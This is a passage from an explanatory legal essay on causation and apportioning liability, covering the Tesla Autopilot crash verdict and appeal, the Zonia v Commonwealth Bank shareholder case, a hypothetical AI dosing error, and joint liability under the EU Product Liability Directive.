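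The evidence against McGee was strong. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) emphasised that he had been speeding in the dark and had dropped his phone. He was feeling for it with one hand while his foot pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. He admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

The claimants argued that Tesla should have designed Autopilot to prevent this kind of inattention. They said Autopilot should have refused to work on roads it was not designed for, used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and braked for obstacles outside the car's lane. When the trial began, Fortune (2025) reported their claim that Autopilot had also detected the Tahoe but had not warned McGee. Tesla replied that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided the crash and that its manuals told drivers to stay ready to intervene.

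Tesla also argued that McGee was the only cause. The defendants in March had said the same about the drunk driver. Under that decision, Tesla's argument would be weak in Australia, because one obvious danger of a system that steers for people is that they will stop watching the road. Tesla's better argument was that the claimants' experts were only speculating that a different design would have changed what McGee did. If Autopilot had refused to work on that road, he might have watched the road because he had to steer, or he might have reached for the phone anyway.

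In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It assigned no fault to Autopilot itself, unlike the mock jurors who gave an AI system a share. Hanson Bridgett (2025) puts the award to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million before any reduction, and the jury valued Angulo's loss at $70 million.

| | Whole loss | Tesla's 33 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
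| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |

Tesla owes only its share because Florida has largely abolished solidary liability in negligence. The Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025) requires courts to enter judgment according to each party's percentage of fault. HPY Law's *How Settlement Credits Work* explains that the rule also covers claims over defective products. A defendant can also ask the jury to assign fault to someone who is not a party. McGee had already settled with the claimants, according to CBT News, so any money for his 67 per cent, or about $86 million, had to come from that settlement.

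On the same findings, an Australian court would hold Tesla liable for the whole compensatory loss, less whatever McGee had paid, and leave Tesla to seek contribution from him. (The loss itself would be far smaller, because Australian statutes limit awards for pain and suffering.)

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, not to compensate anyone. The driver's share of responsibility did not reduce them. Tesla therefore has to pay about $243 million, nearly twice the claimants' whole compensatory loss, although its share of responsibility was only 33 per cent. A New South Wales court could not award punitive damages for a negligent injury.

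Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, several business groups supported Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding one safety technology without adding others, and that the missing features had drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for things that are not there, and the car behind may hit it.

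That is a serious argument about whether the design was defective, but less so about causation. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also wants the court to reverse the verdict. According to Electrek, they ask the court to at least limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and its latest update is the July brief.

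### Zonia and the $3.29 fall

Before a court can divide a loss among wrongdoers, it has to know how much of the loss their wrongs caused. The jury in Benavides did not have to work this out, because the whole loss came from one crash. If a loss also has innocent or unrelated causes, the claimant needs to know who must separate the part those causes produced from the part the wrongs produced.

The High Court of Australia had a chance to answer that question in Zonia Holdings v Commonwealth Bank. The bank had failed to send 53,506 reports of large cash transactions on time to AUSTRAC, the agency that enforces the laws against money laundering. It had also failed to monitor 778,370 accounts properly. Shareholders said the bank should have told the market about these failures by April 2017, and they had paid too much for their shares because it did not.

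AUSTRAC released the information on 3 August 2017, when it also announced that it was suing the bank and alleged further breaches. Zonia Holdings' *Appellants' Joint Submissions* (2026) explain that an expert compared the share price with the wider market and found an abnormal fall of $3.29 a share over two days. Both sides' experts accepted this as a reasonable estimate of the whole announcement's effect, but the method could not show how much of the fall came from each piece of news.

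In 2025 the Full Court of the Federal Court held that the bank had broken its duty to disclose but awarded the shareholders nothing. According to the shareholders, the court required them to prove how much of the $3.29 came from the information the bank had withheld.

The shareholders argued that this was the wrong way round. They first set out to show that the bank's silence had caused some loss. Important bad news lowers the share price in an efficient market, so at least part of the fall probably came from the information the bank had withheld. They compared this to Bonnington, where dust from two sources made a worker ill.

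They next argued that the bank had to produce evidence to attribute some or all of the fall to the other news. They relied on Watts v Rake (1960), in which a defendant blamed part of an injured man's disability on causes other than the accident. Chief Justice Dixon said that if the disabilities could be separated, "it is the defendant who should be required to do the disentangling". The claimant still has to prove the case overall, but the defendant loses on this point if it offers no evidence.

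Finally, they said that a court should do its best to estimate a loss when the defendant's own wrong has made it hard to measure. The classic example is Armory v Delamirie, an eighteenth-century case in which a jeweller refused to return a jewel. The jury could presume that the jewel was of the finest quality unless the jeweller produced it. The bank had similarly made the loss hard to measure, because if it had disclosed its failures on time, the market would have reacted to them separately from the lawsuit.

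This last argument seems persuasive, but Wilson (2026) reported in *Justices Signal Struggles With Causation in CBA Class Action* that two judges questioned the shareholders closely about causation at the hearing in June. Commonwealth Bank of Australia also disputed the shareholders' account of the Full Court's decision, maintaining in its *Respondent's Submissions* (2026) that the court did determine the question of loss.

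The High Court gave judgment on 2 December 2026 without resolving the issue. Australasian Lawyer's *High Court rules for Commonwealth Bank in shareholders' continuous disclosure class actions* (2026) reports that the bank won unanimously because the shareholders had based their claim on an incomplete version of the information. They left out, for example, that a single coding error had caused the late reports, that the bank had since fixed it, and that the late reports were at most 2.3 per cent of all those the bank had lodged. A company must disclose information that is accurate and complete, so the claim failed before the judges reached causation and loss.

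The question could easily come up after an AI failure. For example, a regulator might announce both the overdose and an unrelated leak of the clinic's patient records on the same day, and the clinic might lose $500,000 in bookings and sue the supplier. If the clinic has to separate the two effects, it may need a survey of the patients who left, and it could lose the whole claim without one. If the supplier has to separate them, the clinic needs only to show that the overdose drove some patients away, and the supplier must then produce evidence about the leak.

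The court would apportion the loss only after that. If it attributed $300,000 of the lost bookings to the overdose and assigned 40 per cent of the responsibility to the supplier, the supplier would pay $120,000.

The patient is in a better position, because Watts v Rake was a personal injury case. If the patient already had mild kidney disease and then had kidney failure after the overdose, the supplier could not just suggest that the disease was partly to blame. It would need evidence of how the disease would have progressed without the overdose.

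### Several liable companies under EU law

If the EU's new Product Liability Directive makes several companies liable for the same damage, each can be liable for all of it (Article 12(1)). A patient in the EU could therefore claim the full loss from the supplier, as the manufacturer of the assistant, or from the developer, if its base model was a defective component. National law governs how the companies recover contributions from one another.

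Under Article 13(1), a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by showing that someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. The supplier could not pay the patient less just because the clinic had used an outdated table, although it might recover part of the money from the clinic under national law. The Directive's preamble applies the same rule when an outsider exploits a security weakness in a defective product. Under Article 13(2), however, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage.

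The Directive makes one special rule for small software companies. Suppose a large medical-device company builds a small firm's defective dosing software into its own product. Normally, the large company could pay the patient and then seek reimbursement from the small firm. Article 12(2) removes that right if the small firm was a microenterprise or small enterprise when it put the software on the market and the large company had waived the right by contract. The waiver affects only the two companies, so the patient could still sue the small firm for the whole loss if the large company became insolvent.
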